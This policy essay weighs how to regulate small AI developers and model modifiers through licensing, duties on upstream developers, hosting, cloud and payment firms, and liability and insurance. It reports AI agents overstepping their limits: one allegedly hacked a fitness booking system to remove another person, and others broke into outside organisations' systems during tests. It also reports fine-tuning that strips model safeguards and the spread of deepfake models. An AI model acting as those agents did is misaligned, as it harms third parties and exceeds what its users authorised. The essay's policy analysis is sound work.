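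A federal board would set the entry requirements, write technical and ethical standards, and discipline engineers who broke them. Patients and others could also sue an engineer for malpractice. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance. Sharma also argues that licensing people is better for competition than licensing companies, because a licensed engineer can leave a large firm and start a new one. That engineer would then have to pay the premiums, however, which Sharma acknowledges could become extortionate.

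Critics of licensing say it mostly protects people who already have a licence. Sharma concedes that American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. The proposed remedies include putting members of the public on the board, along with equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers.

In 2013 NCEES, the body that runs American engineering exams, introduced a licensing exam for software engineers. After five sittings had attracted only 81 candidates, it announced that the April 2019 sitting would be the last. The low turnout suggests that a licensed profession would have to be built almost from nothing, which Sharma expects to take years. It doesn't show that a compulsory licence would fail, because most software engineers could work without this one.

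The proposal also has a large gap because it exempts academic research and open-source communities from licensing. Sharma argues that they are not building products for the public, much as a doctor doing laboratory research is not treating patients. This reasoning is sound for an unpublished experiment but applies poorly to a model that thousands of people download. A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result would not need a licence.

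### Too many developers, too little knowledge

The most obvious practical difficulty is the number of modifiers. Reviewing the 73,000 new Qwen derivatives each year would alone occupy about 330 officials. The questions that Williams and colleagues propose would shorten the list considerably. If one derivative in a hundred needed review, three or four officials could handle the resulting 730 a year.

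But those 730 would include the modifiers least likely to register. Özcan and colleagues report thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, from which people deliberately removed the safeguards. Many of these people use pseudonyms or live in other countries. Supporters can fairly answer that a duty to register would still give a regulator grounds, which it may lack today, to act against an unregistered model. The duty would do little about copies people had already downloaded. Williams and colleagues also worry that there might not be enough experts to prepare and check safety cases for a much larger group of developers.

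Capability rules are also circular. A developer can calculate compute in advance but can learn what a model is able to do only by testing it, so everyone would have to run the test to find out whether the law required one. The practical answer is to decide who must test by using signs that are easier to check, such as the original model's compute, the subject of the fine-tuning data, or a jump in scores on the ordinary benchmarks that many developers already run. The test result would then determine what those developers must do. This is a sensible compromise, although it would miss a dangerous model that showed none of the signs, and the tests themselves have limits.

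A rule against knowingly altering safeguards would also cover researchers, who have to try to remove a safeguard to find out whether it is robust. Williams and colleagues would let modifiers comply by confining the model to a restricted environment, as a careful laboratory would do anyway. A law could go further and apply only when someone publishes the modified weights or offers the model to others, which would leave most safety experiments unaffected. It would still burden researchers who publish modified weights so that others can check their work, and access for verified researchers would only partly make up for that.

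### Evidence that would settle the matter

Better incident records would help most. European food businesses must be able to identify who supplied a product and whom they sold it to, so that investigators can trace contamination in both directions. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could similarly record which model they started from and what they changed. Exempting modifiers would be hard to defend if investigators then traced serious harm to modified versions of models whose original developers had followed the rules, but much more reasonable if they kept tracing it to unmodified models.

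Researchers could study this without waiting for incidents. They could take several hundred derivatives of a model that had passed its safety tests, test them all for dangerous abilities, and count how many failed. They would also need to test the original with its safeguards removed. If that test predicted nearly all the failures, regulators could put the duty on the upstream developer and leave most modifiers alone. If many derivatives had gained dangerous abilities that the original lacked, the derivatives would need testing too, and there would be a strong case for making their developers do it.

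## The case for placing duties on the companies small developers depend on

About 73,000 Qwen derivatives reach Hugging Face in a year. They have many authors, but they all depend on one upstream developer and one host. Supporters of a third approach would make companies like these do some of the safety work, along with cloud and payment companies. They accept that small developers can cause harm, but doubt that a regulator will ever find most of those developers, whereas it can find the companies that small developers rely on.

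*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls developers and hosting platforms "critical bottlenecks" in the supply of tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. Most of the evidence for placing duties on these companies concerns such images, because researchers can count the models people use to make them.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight platforms for image models whose makers advertised them for purposes such as pornography, violence or copying protected characters. They found 23,947, from 7,372 developers. Two sites listed 79% of them, and nearly three-quarters were versions of three families of model. The researchers pooled the rules of seven platforms to decide which models to count, so some of these models may not break the rules of their own host.

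### Upstream developers

An upstream developer has the most control when it sells fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends in training examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on its own servers, and the customer uses that copy over the internet without holding the weights. According to Williams and colleagues, a law could require the developer to vet customers, watch for training data about chemical or biological weapons, check whether a modification had weakened the safeguards, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Several large developers say they already monitor customers and limit the rate at which customers can fine-tune.

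A law could also limit the size of a modification. One suggestion is to block fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute, or to require extra checks above that level. Either rule would affect few small developers. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, 10% is 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 1,500 times the compute needed to fine-tune it on a billion tokens.

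Inspecting the training data is more useful, but a customer can disguise harmful examples so that they pass the company's filters. Gomes points out that the well-known experiment in which ten examples undermined a model's safety training also worked on a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Monitoring also has drawbacks for honest customers, because the company may store their conversations for long periods, or forbid modification altogether if it decides that is the easiest way to comply.

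Guidance would be cheaper. Williams and colleagues suggest that upstream developers tell modifiers which changes are likely to make a model more dangerous, recommend tests for modified models, and label versions clearly so that others can trace a fault. Although this wouldn't stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards, it would help the company with the medicine-dosing model, which wants a safe product but knows little about how the original model was built.

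The main objection to regulating upstream developers is that they lose control of the models that cause most concern. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor how people use the model, and Williams and colleagues accept that many of the possible duties would be impractical. Supporters reply that the choices a developer makes before release still affect what people can do with the model afterwards.

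Kamachee and colleagues compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its servers, filtered sexual images out of its training data, and blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which it had trained on web data that included sexual material. The model came with a filter, but users could switch it off. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people, whereas versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making them. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from filtering the training data and prompts and how much from keeping the weights private.

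The evidence on filtering alone is better for language models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes joint research in which removing harmful material from the training data was over ten times as effective against later malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training.

Filtering training data works less well when someone modifying the model can easily supply what the developer left out. The developers of Wan, an open-weight video generator from Alibaba, say they filtered out inappropriate content. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, nevertheless attributed to Wan 66.5% of the 8,203 sexual deepfake videos they collected from an anonymous forum early in 2026. Pornography is easy to find and train on, but detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen is much scarcer, so filtering may be a better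 safeguard there.

A law could also require the upstream developer to try malicious fine-tuning on its own model before publishing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to leave a margin for improvements by others. If a score of 50% on some test counts as dangerous and people who modify the model typically add ten percentage points, the developer would have to act at 40%.

### Hosting platforms

A hosting platform can see what modifiers publish, which the upstream developer often can't. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deal with harmful uploads. The platforms relied on licences, access restrictions, automated checks and open discussion of their policies, all of which Gorwa and Veale consider important but limited.

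On Hugging Face, for example, a developer can gate a model, requiring people to log in and accept terms, or wait for approval, before downloading it. Gating is optional, but a law could require it for models with certain abilities. The platform also scans files for malicious code, which helps protect people who download a model but doesn't test what the model can do.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), measured how easily people could download a model made to imitate a real person. It began with every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these, downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that change what a larger model produces.

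They then took 15,349 versions of two image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out rarely used ones. They labelled each version by hand from its name and description. About 2,080 imitated real people, and 96% of those targeted women. The researchers generated no images, so they could not tell how many of the models people had used for sexual content, although many tags and descriptions suggested that purpose.

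At the time, Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages but not the models that could make them. Hugging Face's ban was broader, covering content published without the consent of the people it depicted. Of the Flux versions on Civitai, 35% imitated real people, compared with 14.5% of those on Hugging Face. For Stable Diffusion, the figures were 11% and 0.3%. The rules may explain only part of this difference, since the sites attract different users and the Civitai sample contained only LoRAs.

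The Oxford figures also suggest that enforcement would be easiest against the busiest uploaders. One account had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, so banning such accounts would remove many models. But half of the 2,804 accounts had uploaded only one each.

Checking every model is harder, because Hugging Face grew by about 2,500 models a day in the first seven months of 2026. Automated tools can sort models by their descriptions. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to do this, and when people checked a sample, about 12% of its harmful labels were wrong. That is accurate enough to choose models for human review, but not to delete them automatically. A platform could review only models that become popular, since 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories draw nearly all downloads. But it would miss many of the deepfake models, which averaged only about 430 downloads each on Civitai.

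Automated checks also need a description to examine. Wang and colleagues found that 80% of 942 Hugging Face repositories that stored copies of image models for an archive site had no description or an empty one. A law could require every upload to name the original model and state what the modifier changed. A platform could easily ensure that each upload has a description, but not that the description is true.

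The platform has less excuse when it runs the model itself. Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small applications that anyone can use in a web browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) prompted nine highly ranked image-editing models to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking their output.

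In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain its reported claim that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. A week after its audit, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce such images. The platform could therefore probably test each Space before listing it, even if filtering every request is impractical.

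### Cloud companies

Training a large model takes more chips than most small developers own, so many rent them from cloud companies. A law could require these companies to verify customers' identities, keep records and turn away anyone a regulator had barred. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to check foreign customers' identities and report those who trained certain very large models.

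A company that only rents out machines knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. That is enough to notice a very large training run but not a dangerous modification. At the chip speed and price used earlier, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes

4.2 × 10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.05 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 290 chip-hours, which costs less than 600 dollars. Nothing on the bill would distinguish a customer removing refusals from one teaching the model to write legal letters. An identity check would still help investigators after an incident.

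Some cloud companies run the models for their customers and know much more. OctoML generated images for Civitai from its users' prompts, and OctoML executives had said that some of the results could count as child pornography, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. OctoML introduced new restrictions after the news site reported this in December 2023, and within days it ended the contract, as Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* recounts. OctoML had the information before the publicity, and this is an argument for a legal duty on companies to act on what they know.

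Many people who modify models don't need the cloud. Hawkins and colleagues found tutorials for making a LoRA of a particular person from about 20 photographs, in 15 minutes, on a consumer computer. Gomes warns that restrictions drive people to unmonitored copies of models, but thinks more of them would stay in a monitored cloud if access were subsidised.

### Payment firms and the Civitai ban

Payment firms can act faster than a legislature. Civitai sold a virtual currency called Buzz, which users could spend on generating images or offer to others as a reward for making something. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these offers from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 asked for content depicting real people. Civitai's own rating system had marked the example pictures in 24 of those 323 offers as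 adult material.

In April 2025, under pressure from payment firms, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content. It also made depictions of real people harder to find and stopped people from earning money on them (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). It still lost card payments from 23 May (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). Civitai then banned models of real people entirely, a change it attributed partly to new American and European laws (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

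Users had already begun to organise. They copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Others went to the archive site, which publishes no content rules and received many listings from Civitai the day after the April changes. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) records a brief rise in sharing of such tools on the forum 4chan two months after the ban.

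Critics conclude that content moves to other hosts. Cui and colleagues found that almost all the sexual models that forum users linked to were available through one archive, and that 63% of the models shared there had disappeared from their original site at least once. A deletion order therefore achieves much less than a check before publication.

Supporters can draw their best reply from the same study. Of the models shared through that archive, 99.6% had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, so checks at two companies could have stopped nearly all of them before they spread. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to only 424 Hugging Face accounts. Much of the material had moved from one large American platform to another, and a rule covering both would have made that move harder.

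*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines activity on three forums after another major deepfake site closed in May 2025 because a service provider dropped it. The study used activity in the forums' other pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the closure and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the House of Representatives had passed a week earlier. Actual activity was higher than estimated on all three forums, although on one it had started to rise beforehand. This is good evidence that users moved, but the study doesn't subtract the activity lost on the closed site, so total activity could still have fallen.

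Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people get around them, because many others give up. This is plausible for people who want a ready-made tool, but less so for people with the skill to modify models themselves. Nobody has measured how many abusive images people made before and after Civitai's ban, which would settle the question.

### Private companies as regulators

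Payment firms don't answer to voters, and a developer they cut off may have nowhere to appeal. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* reports that payment firms have also forced shops to remove games that did no comparable harm. Hosting platforms can also make mistakes, and people can exploit their filters. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had filled their models' descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases so that strictly moderated sites might delete stolen copies.

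A law could limit this power by defining which models a company must remove and requiring it to give developers reasons and a right of appeal. Gorwa and Veale think platforms could control models carefully and proportionately if they put more resources into it. The case for duties is stronger for platforms than for payment firms, because a platform can remove one model, while a payment firm usually has to threaten to stop serving the whole site, including everything lawful on it.

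### Which small developers these duties would reach

| Small developer | Who could check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Application builder using a model on an upstream developer's servers | Upstream developer | Misuse that looks like ordinary traffic |
| Company that buys fine-tuning as a service | Upstream developer | Disguised training data |
| Startup that trains its own model | Cloud company, and a hosting platform if it publishes the weights | What the model can do, unless someone tests it |
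| University group with its own computers | Hosting platform | Everything before publication |
| Hobbyist who fine-tunes at home and uploads the result | Hosting platform | Copies shared privately |
| Volunteer network training across many homes | Hosting platform | The training itself |

Some of the companies in the middle column are small too. Civitai had about 3 million registered users by late 2024 but had raised only just over $5 million in venture funding, according to Ghosh and colleagues. Arcee is the upstream developer for anyone who fine-tunes Trinity Large. Duties on upstream developers and platforms would fall on some of the firms this approach is meant to spare, unless the law also set a threshold for them.

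Someone who downloads a model, changes it at home and never publishes the result has no dealings with these companies after the download. The only safeguards then are whatever the upstream developer did before release and the ordinary law against using the model to hurt someone.

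## The case for liability and insurance

Advocates of liability think it can work without a list of covered models. Anyone harmed by a model could sue whoever was responsible, even if the model took little compute to train. Developers who expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. They can also choose the precautions themselves, which is useful because they usually know their products better than regulators do.

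In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI providers, thinks existing consumer and product law can do much of the regulating while Washington is deadlocked. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the common law is flexible enough to deal with new technology, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues on economic grounds that developers should pay for the risks they create, because companies do too much of anything whose costs fall on other people.

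Even some critics of AI regulation accept part of the case for liability. Ball's draft federal statute is meant to replace state rules on how developers design, train and test models, but it would leave the common law in place.

Lawsuits are a poor remedy for small harms. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Suing would cost that person far more than the class.

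### One overdose under three doctrines

Suppose the two-person dosing company sells its fine-tuned model to an American care home. The model recommends ten times the right dose, a carer gives it, and a resident suffers permanent kidney damage. The resident has no contract with the company but could try three kinds of claim.

In a negligence claim, the resident must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The resident's lawyer might discover that the company had fine-tuned the model again without repeating its safety test. Some courts compare the cost of a skipped precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Under that comparison, skipping a 2,000-dollar test was careless if the test would have cut the chance of a million-dollar injury by one percentage point, which is a 10,000-dollar reduction in expected harm.

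The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence is hard to prove while norms for AI safety are still emerging. But the resident may be able to prove it without having an expert explain the model's weights. Anat Lior, another law professor, notes that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light. A court might also infer fault from a tenfold overdose.

Product liability concerns the product more than the developer's conduct. The resident must show that the product was defective, perhaps because it had no upper limit on doses or no warning to check them. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have disagreed about whether they apply to software. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim over a chatbot go ahead, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* recounts. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot was defective. In many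 states, the resident would also have to show that a reasonable safer design was available, which brings the claim close to negligence.

Under strict liability for ultrahazardous activity, the resident would need to prove only that the activity caused the injury. The company's precautions would be no defence. Courts apply this doctrine to activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however careful people are. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI also qualifies because developers cannot entirely prevent it from breaking into computers. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for physical harm, not stolen data.

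The resident's injury is physical, but strict liability is unlikely to apply to a dosing adviser, because ordinary care can make medical software reasonably safe. Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on any AI maker under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful.

The resident might prefer to sue the upstream developer, which has more money, but that developer would probably blame the fine-tuning. The Institute for Law & AI warns that existing law may treat a malicious person's changes to a model as breaking the chain of causation, which would free the original developer from liability. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists open-source release among the limits on the scope of product liability.

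### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has had no-fault liability for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear how far this covered software. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly counts software, including AI systems and software supplied online, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

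If the care home were in Europe, the resident would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court could order the dosing company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refused. The court would also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a company that ignores them could therefore find it harder to defend a claim. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the resident may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

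The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model as a hobby is therefore not liable under it, though national negligence law still applies. The exclusion ends if the student charges for the model, or takes users' personal data in return and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Courts may have to decide how the exclusion applies to a company like Alibaba, which gives away weights but sells cloud services.

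A firm that builds non-commercial software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. If the dosing company had started from the student's model, it would have to compensate the resident even for a fault the student had introduced. This liability gives such a company good reason to test what it downloads.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or makes an existing one worse. The directive has no equivalent of the AI Act's one-third compute rule, so a small fine-tuning run that removes a safeguard could count. The modifier can escape liability by proving that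 the defect was in a part the modification did not affect. That would be difficult with a language model, because fine-tuning can alter behaviour on unrelated subjects.

A company that modifies a model, or sells the modified model under its own name, is liable under the directive. Gomes describes deployers of modified models as liable too, but a care home that only uses the software is not a manufacturer, and the resident would have to sue it under national law.

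Small software makers get one concession. A company that builds another firm's software into its product and has to pay for a defect in that software can normally try to recover the money from the software maker. If the software maker has fewer than 50 staff and meets the EU's financial limits for a small enterprise, the company can waive this right by contract. The injured person can still sue the software maker directly.

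A manufacturer also has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. It might help with a newly discovered weakness in language models, but not with a dosing error that an ordinary test would have found.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Only individuals can claim under the product directive, and they cannot claim for financial loss alone. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help claimants, including businesses, bring claims based on fault. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

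Calls to revive it grew in 2026 after AI agents got into outside organisations' systems during tests. In an interview in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, names Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. One clear gap is that a hacked business cannot use the product directive, which may not cover a model still in testing anyway, because the model may not be on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that the AI Act deals adequately with autonomous agents, but the Act's fines don't compensate a hacked business.

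### Proposals in Congress

The same incidents prompted American proposals. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may not make clear who is responsible. Ohm told senators that the need to prove intent can limit the use of hacking laws, because legislators wrote them for human offenders.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act. Roll Call reports that the bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and would confirm that criminal hacking penalties apply to both. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes the bill as planned, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators had introduced it.

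Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A small team that forgot to repeat a test would probably be careless but not reckless.

Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties harmed by AI agents to sue the developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had been working on a separate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Ohm went further than Hawley and urged Congress to make developers and deployers strictly liable for deaths and serious injuries from AI-related cyberattacks.

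Reports of these proposals mostly divide responsibility between the people who make AI and the people who use it, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model does both. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an AI product as a developer, even for personal use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The definition has no size threshold, so it could include both the dosing company and a hobbyist.

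The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, covers modification in the most detail. Under the bill, the frontier developer counts as the manufacturer unless it can prove that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Substantial alteration does not include routine fine-tuning or any change that the original developer should have known its release would make possible. A company that publishes weights could therefore remain liable after someone strips out the safeguards, because people do this so often that the company could hardly claim not to have expected it.

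### Developers who cannot pay

A court award helps a victim only if the defendant can pay it. Many small developers are "judgment-proof", meaning they are too poor to pay the damages a court could award.

Take a precaution that costs 20,000 dollars a year and cuts the yearly chance of a 50-million-dollar harm from 1% to 0.5%. It reduces the expected harm to society by

0.005 × 50 million = 250,000 dollars a year

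which is more than twelve times what it costs. But a developer worth 200,000 dollars cannot lose more than it owns. Under strict liability, it gains only

0.005 × 200,000 = 1,000 dollars a year

so it does not buy the precaution. If the harm then occurs, the victims recover at most 0.4% of their loss.

| What the developer is worth | Its yearly gain from the precaution | Does it pay to buy? |
|---|---|---|
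| 200,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars | No |
| 2 million dollars | 10,000 dollars | No |
| 4 million dollars | 20,000 dollars | It breaks even |
| 50 million dollars or more | 250,000 dollars | Yes |

A negligence rule gives the poorest developer a slightly better incentive. If the precaution counts as reasonable care, buying it removes the 1% annual risk of losing 200,000 dollars. That benefit is worth 2,000 dollars a year, which is still a tenth of the precaution's price.

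Many developers would take precautions anyway, out of conscience or concern for their reputation. But the law is supposed to influence the ones who would not, and here it has almost no effect on them. Companies can be judgment-proof too, not only hobbyists. Even Arcee, valued at just over a billion dollars, could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Character.AI, the company in the *Garcia* case, filed for bankruptcy in 2026. When a company goes bankrupt, people with unpaid claims normally have to share what is left with its other creditors.

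### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to carry insurance, as most governments require drivers to do. Victims would then have a source of money, and insurers could charge less to developers who take precautions.

In the example, an insurer would have to charge at least 500,000 dollars a year for full cover without the precaution and 250,000 with it. The developer would then have good reason to spend 20,000 dollars on the precaution, since doing so would save it 250,000. But a developer worth 200,000 dollars may be unable to pay even the lower premium and would have to stop. That is a good outcome only if its product is worth less to the public than the 270,000 dollars a year that the remaining risk and the precaution cost. A developer that gives its product away could be forced to stop even when the product is worth more than that, because it has no revenue to pay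 the premium.

A smaller compulsory policy would be cheaper but might not change the developer's behaviour. The precaution costs 20,000 dollars, but with a million dollars of cover it only reduces the premium from 10,000 to 5,000 dollars. The cover has to reach about 4 million dollars before the saving equals the cost. So a legislature that set a low minimum to spare small firms would get some compensation for victims but little extra safety.

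Insurers also need to know how likely the harm is and whether a developer takes the precaution. Some have sold AI cover. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the startup Armilla launched AI liability policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Other insurers want to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover.

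Insurance is most practical for a product like the dosing adviser, which has known customers and an error rate that an insurer can measure. Insurance for downloadable weights is much harder to price, because neither the developer nor the insurer can see who is using them or for what. Many claims could also arrive at once, since a flaw in one popular model may affect thousands of its derivatives. If no insurer would cover published weights, compulsory insurance would effectively ban publishing them.

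American nuclear operators buy private insurance and must contribute to a shared fund if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage. This works for a small number of wealthy companies, but a similar fund for small AI developers would need money from someone else, perhaps upstream developers or the state. The EU's product liability directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover damages from anyone.

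### Making hosts and deployers liable

A company with more money has more to lose, so it would pay for the $20,000 precaution itself or insist that the small developer pay for it. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, meaning a victim can collect the full amount from either.

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would apply this rule to distributors and deployers of a defective frontier model if their conduct was a direct enough cause of the harm. It counts hosting a model, or fine-tuning it for resale, as distribution. The bill would also void contracts that make small companies pay for a frontier developer's liability.

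Deployers are already liable for some of their AI systems' mistakes. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after booking. The airline refused to honour the promise, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate him. The AI LEAD Act would let some deployers leave a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the dosing company were bankrupt, the care home might therefore have to stay in the case.

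This could work well for commercial products, because a care home can ask for test results before it buys. But a hosting platform cannot investigate every upload, and its cheapest response to a large liability might be to exclude developers it doesn't know. Kahn adds that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A company that has to pay for the harm an application causes may prefer to build the application itself, which would hurt small developers who rely on its model.

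*Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) examines a March 2026 White House framework, which recommends that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. A victim would then have to seek compensation from the person who misused the model, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

### Safe harbours and graded shields

A legislature could offer a safe harbour, which protects developers who meet a standard, instead of adding defendants. MultiState notes that some state proposals offer one to companies that follow practices like NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A safe harbour appeals to small teams because they know in advance what they must do to be protected.

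The effect of a safe harbour again depends on how much the developer has to lose. If the 20,000-dollar precaution brought complete immunity, the developer worth 200,000 dollars would save only the 2,000 dollars a year that liability was costing it. A wealthy company could avoid an expected 500,000 dollars a year in liability by taking the same precaution. But if the harm still occurred, the company's victims would get nothing, even though it could have paid them.

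OpenAI supported an Illinois bill of this type, SB 3444, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill would limit lawsuits over disasters such as 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Those conditions require much less than proof that the model was safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that proposed safe harbours may bring no meaningful governance in return.

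Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, following a standard does not by itself defeat a claim. Courts would still consider how well a developer tested its system, including whether it tested again after fine-tuning. When a standard is weak, this is better than giving full immunity to developers who follow it, though it leaves small teams less certain whether they would be liable.

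Liability could also vary with the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action* (2024) proposes strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and a presumption of negligence for the next level down, which a developer could rebut by proving that it had taken care. Specialised systems would follow the rules of their own field. The dosing adviser would probably fall under medical law, whatever the size of the company, while a small team with a highly capable general model could be strictly liable.

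The RISE Act of 2025, a federal bill reproduced by congress.wiki, would protect qualifying developers from claims over errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client. The idea is that a trained person can catch the mistake. If a doctor had prescribed the resident's overdose on the adviser's recommendation, the resident might have to sue the doctor, who usually carries malpractice insurance. The bill would not protect the developer if the product gave the same advice directly to a patient, or in cases of fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

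### Would strict liability curtail open development?

Kahn lists damage to open-source AI as a possible drawback of strict liability. A developer that publishes a model's weights might have to pay for what strangers do with the model, but cannot charge for each use to cover those claims.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model bill for the states, shows how far liability could extend. It would make a frontier developer that publishes weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from models that others derive from its own. The developer could not defend itself by showing that it had tested carefully.

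One reply is that the bill would not apply to small developers. It covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run and control a model capable of catastrophic harm. It exempts universities, as well as independent hosting platforms, deployers and downstream developers that are not themselves frontier developers. Small developers that build on large companies' published models could still suffer indirectly if those companies stopped publishing them.

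The institute's product liability bill is less reassuring because its definition of a frontier developer uses "or" where the catastrophic harm bill uses "and". Anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a sufficiently capable general model would count, regardless of how much compute they had used. The bill excludes models built and used for a single well-defined task, which may exempt the dosing company, but it could cover a volunteer who maintains a modified general model.

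Supporters of strict liability also reply on economic grounds that if a developer decides not to publish because the expected damages exceed what publication is worth, the law has prevented a release that would have done more harm than good. This argument assumes that the developer receives all the benefits of publishing, but most of them go to other people, such as researchers who study the model and startups that build on it. A developer who pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit will hold back some models that would have done more good than harm. A negligence rule reduces this problem because a developer who has taken reasonable care before publishing does not pay damages.

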